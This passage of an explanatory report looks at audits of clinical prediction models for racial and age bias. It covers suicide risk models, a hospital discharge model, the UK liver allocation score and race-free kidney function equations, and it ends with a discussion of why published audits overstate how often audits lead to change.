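The figure for Black patients rests on very little data. In the whole dataset, 65 visits by Black patients preceded a suicide. About half of these would be in the test data, and the published 10.0% fits 3 flagged visits out of 30. Since each suicide followed about four visits on average, those 30 visits may represent only seven or eight people. Even an accurate model would produce part of the gap, because Black patients' suicide rate is low.

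The model's performance for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity is a more serious problem. It ranked their risk poorly and missed nearly three quarters of their visits that preceded a suicide. A low base rate cannot explain these errors, because this group had the highest suicide rate.

Coley said in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) that health systems should pause before implementing a model that fails such an audit. No health system had to withdraw these models, because none was using them. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) explains that Kaiser Permanente's clinics were using models that predict suicide attempts instead of deaths. An audit of the model used in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance.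 Attempts are more common than deaths, so there are more events for training and auditing the model.

A hospital can also catch a problem while a model is still in development. UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* describes a model that the hospital's analysts were building to identify patients likely to go home early, so that a case manager could clear obstacles to their discharge. Adding the patient's postcode made the predictions more accurate. But people from poor or mostly African-American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have directed the extra help away from them. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this harm, which would have come from how the hospital planned to use the predictions, so the analysts had to ask who would receive the case managers' time.

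### The UK liver score

The dispute over the formula that allocates donated livers in the United Kingdom stems from a similar problem of purpose. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes how, since 2018, the service has scored how much adult patients across the country would benefit from a particular liver and offered it to the patient with the highest score.

Patient groups object that the score counts only the first five years of benefit. Two invented patients show why this matters:

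| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 4 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 11 |
| Real gain | 26 years | 10 years |
| Gain within five years | 1 year | 4 years |

The older patient would be ranked first for the liver even if every prediction were exactly right. An audit that compared predicted and actual five-year survival by age would find no fault, just as an audit of costs would have found none in the care-management algorithm. The older patient has a serious claim to the liver, because they will die much sooner without it. But a health service should make that choice openly instead of leaving it implicit in a five-year limit.

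In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), written in response to the formal review, the patient groups also question how much weight the score gives to age. They quote an analysis which found that some older patients had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with more urgent disease, even when the older patients were too well to meet the usual transplant criteria.

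The official response has been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that the service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. Patient groups were still asking it to reconsider the five-year limit in September 2025. In a 2025 summary, NHS Blood and Transplant said that its statisticians would evaluate and implement any changes the review required, but no revised formula appears to have followed so far.

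### Kidney equations and the measured effect on waiting lists

The effects of removing race from kidney function equations are much more clearly documented. Doctors use a blood test, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys appear healthier. In the United States, an adult can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 instead, and couldn't start building up time until the disease got worse.

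In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that did not use race. From January 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old calculation had delayed and to credit them with the lost time. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received an average of about two years' credit. This credit also moved other patients down the waiting list. The count measures a change in access to transplants and does not by itself show how many patients lived longer.

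Several features made this easier than repairing a learned model:

- **The fault was visible.** Anyone could read the multiplier in the published equation. A learned model can treat groups differently with no input for race, and an auditor discovers this only by comparing its predictions with outcomes.
- **One rule applied everywhere.** The network could order every transplant hospital to make the same correction. Hospitals use learned models in different versions and with different thresholds, and no comparable body can order a change.
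- **Hospitals could recalculate the past.** Old blood tests were enough to show when each patient would have qualified. A hospital that did not keep a model's inputs cannot work out whom a better version would have flagged.

In the data used to test it, the equation without race tended to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. Doctors accepted these errors partly because the old equation's errors had delayed care for Black patients, who were already less likely to receive a transplant. Doctors can also order a cystatin C blood test when they need a more precise estimate.

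### Why published cases exaggerate how often audits lead to change

Organisations choose which audits to make public, and those that fixed a problem have more reason to publish than those that left it alone. Suppose 40 hospitals find a serious gap and 10 of them act on it. If 8 of those 10 publish their results, but only 3 of the other 30 do, 8 of the 11 published audits will describe a change. A reader would conclude that 73% of such audits lead to action, when the true figure is 25%.

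The insurers and hospitals that *Scientific American* contacted stayed silent, and the VA refused to share data on flagged veterans, which both fit this pattern. Vendors' contracts can also prevent a hospital from publishing audit results. No one knows the real proportions, because no register lists hospitals' audits.

Even the published cases can appear more successful than they were. Researchers who test a correction on old records may call it effective, and later authors may cite it as a repair the hospital made. The Mount Sinai study is easy to misread this way. The 84% reduction in the care-management case also comes from a test on the developer's data, but it often appears beside the 46.5% as if both were results for patients who received care.

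Stated intentions are weak evidence too. In the Stanford audit, all ten decision makers surveyed said subgroup results would affect their decision, but a hospital that has already paid for a model and trained staff to use it may find reasons to keep it.

An audit can be useful even if it changes nothing. Kaiser Permanente had no reason to alter its suicide-attempt model after the audit in Washington found no disparity, and that result deserves publication as much as a failure does. Researchers found that the VA's model missed most suicides among legal-involved veterans, then tested a modest improvement and published both results. There is no public record of whether the VA considered the change. An outsider can't tell whether leaving a model unchanged was reasonable or neglectful without the hospital's own record of what the audit found, who decided what to do, and why.
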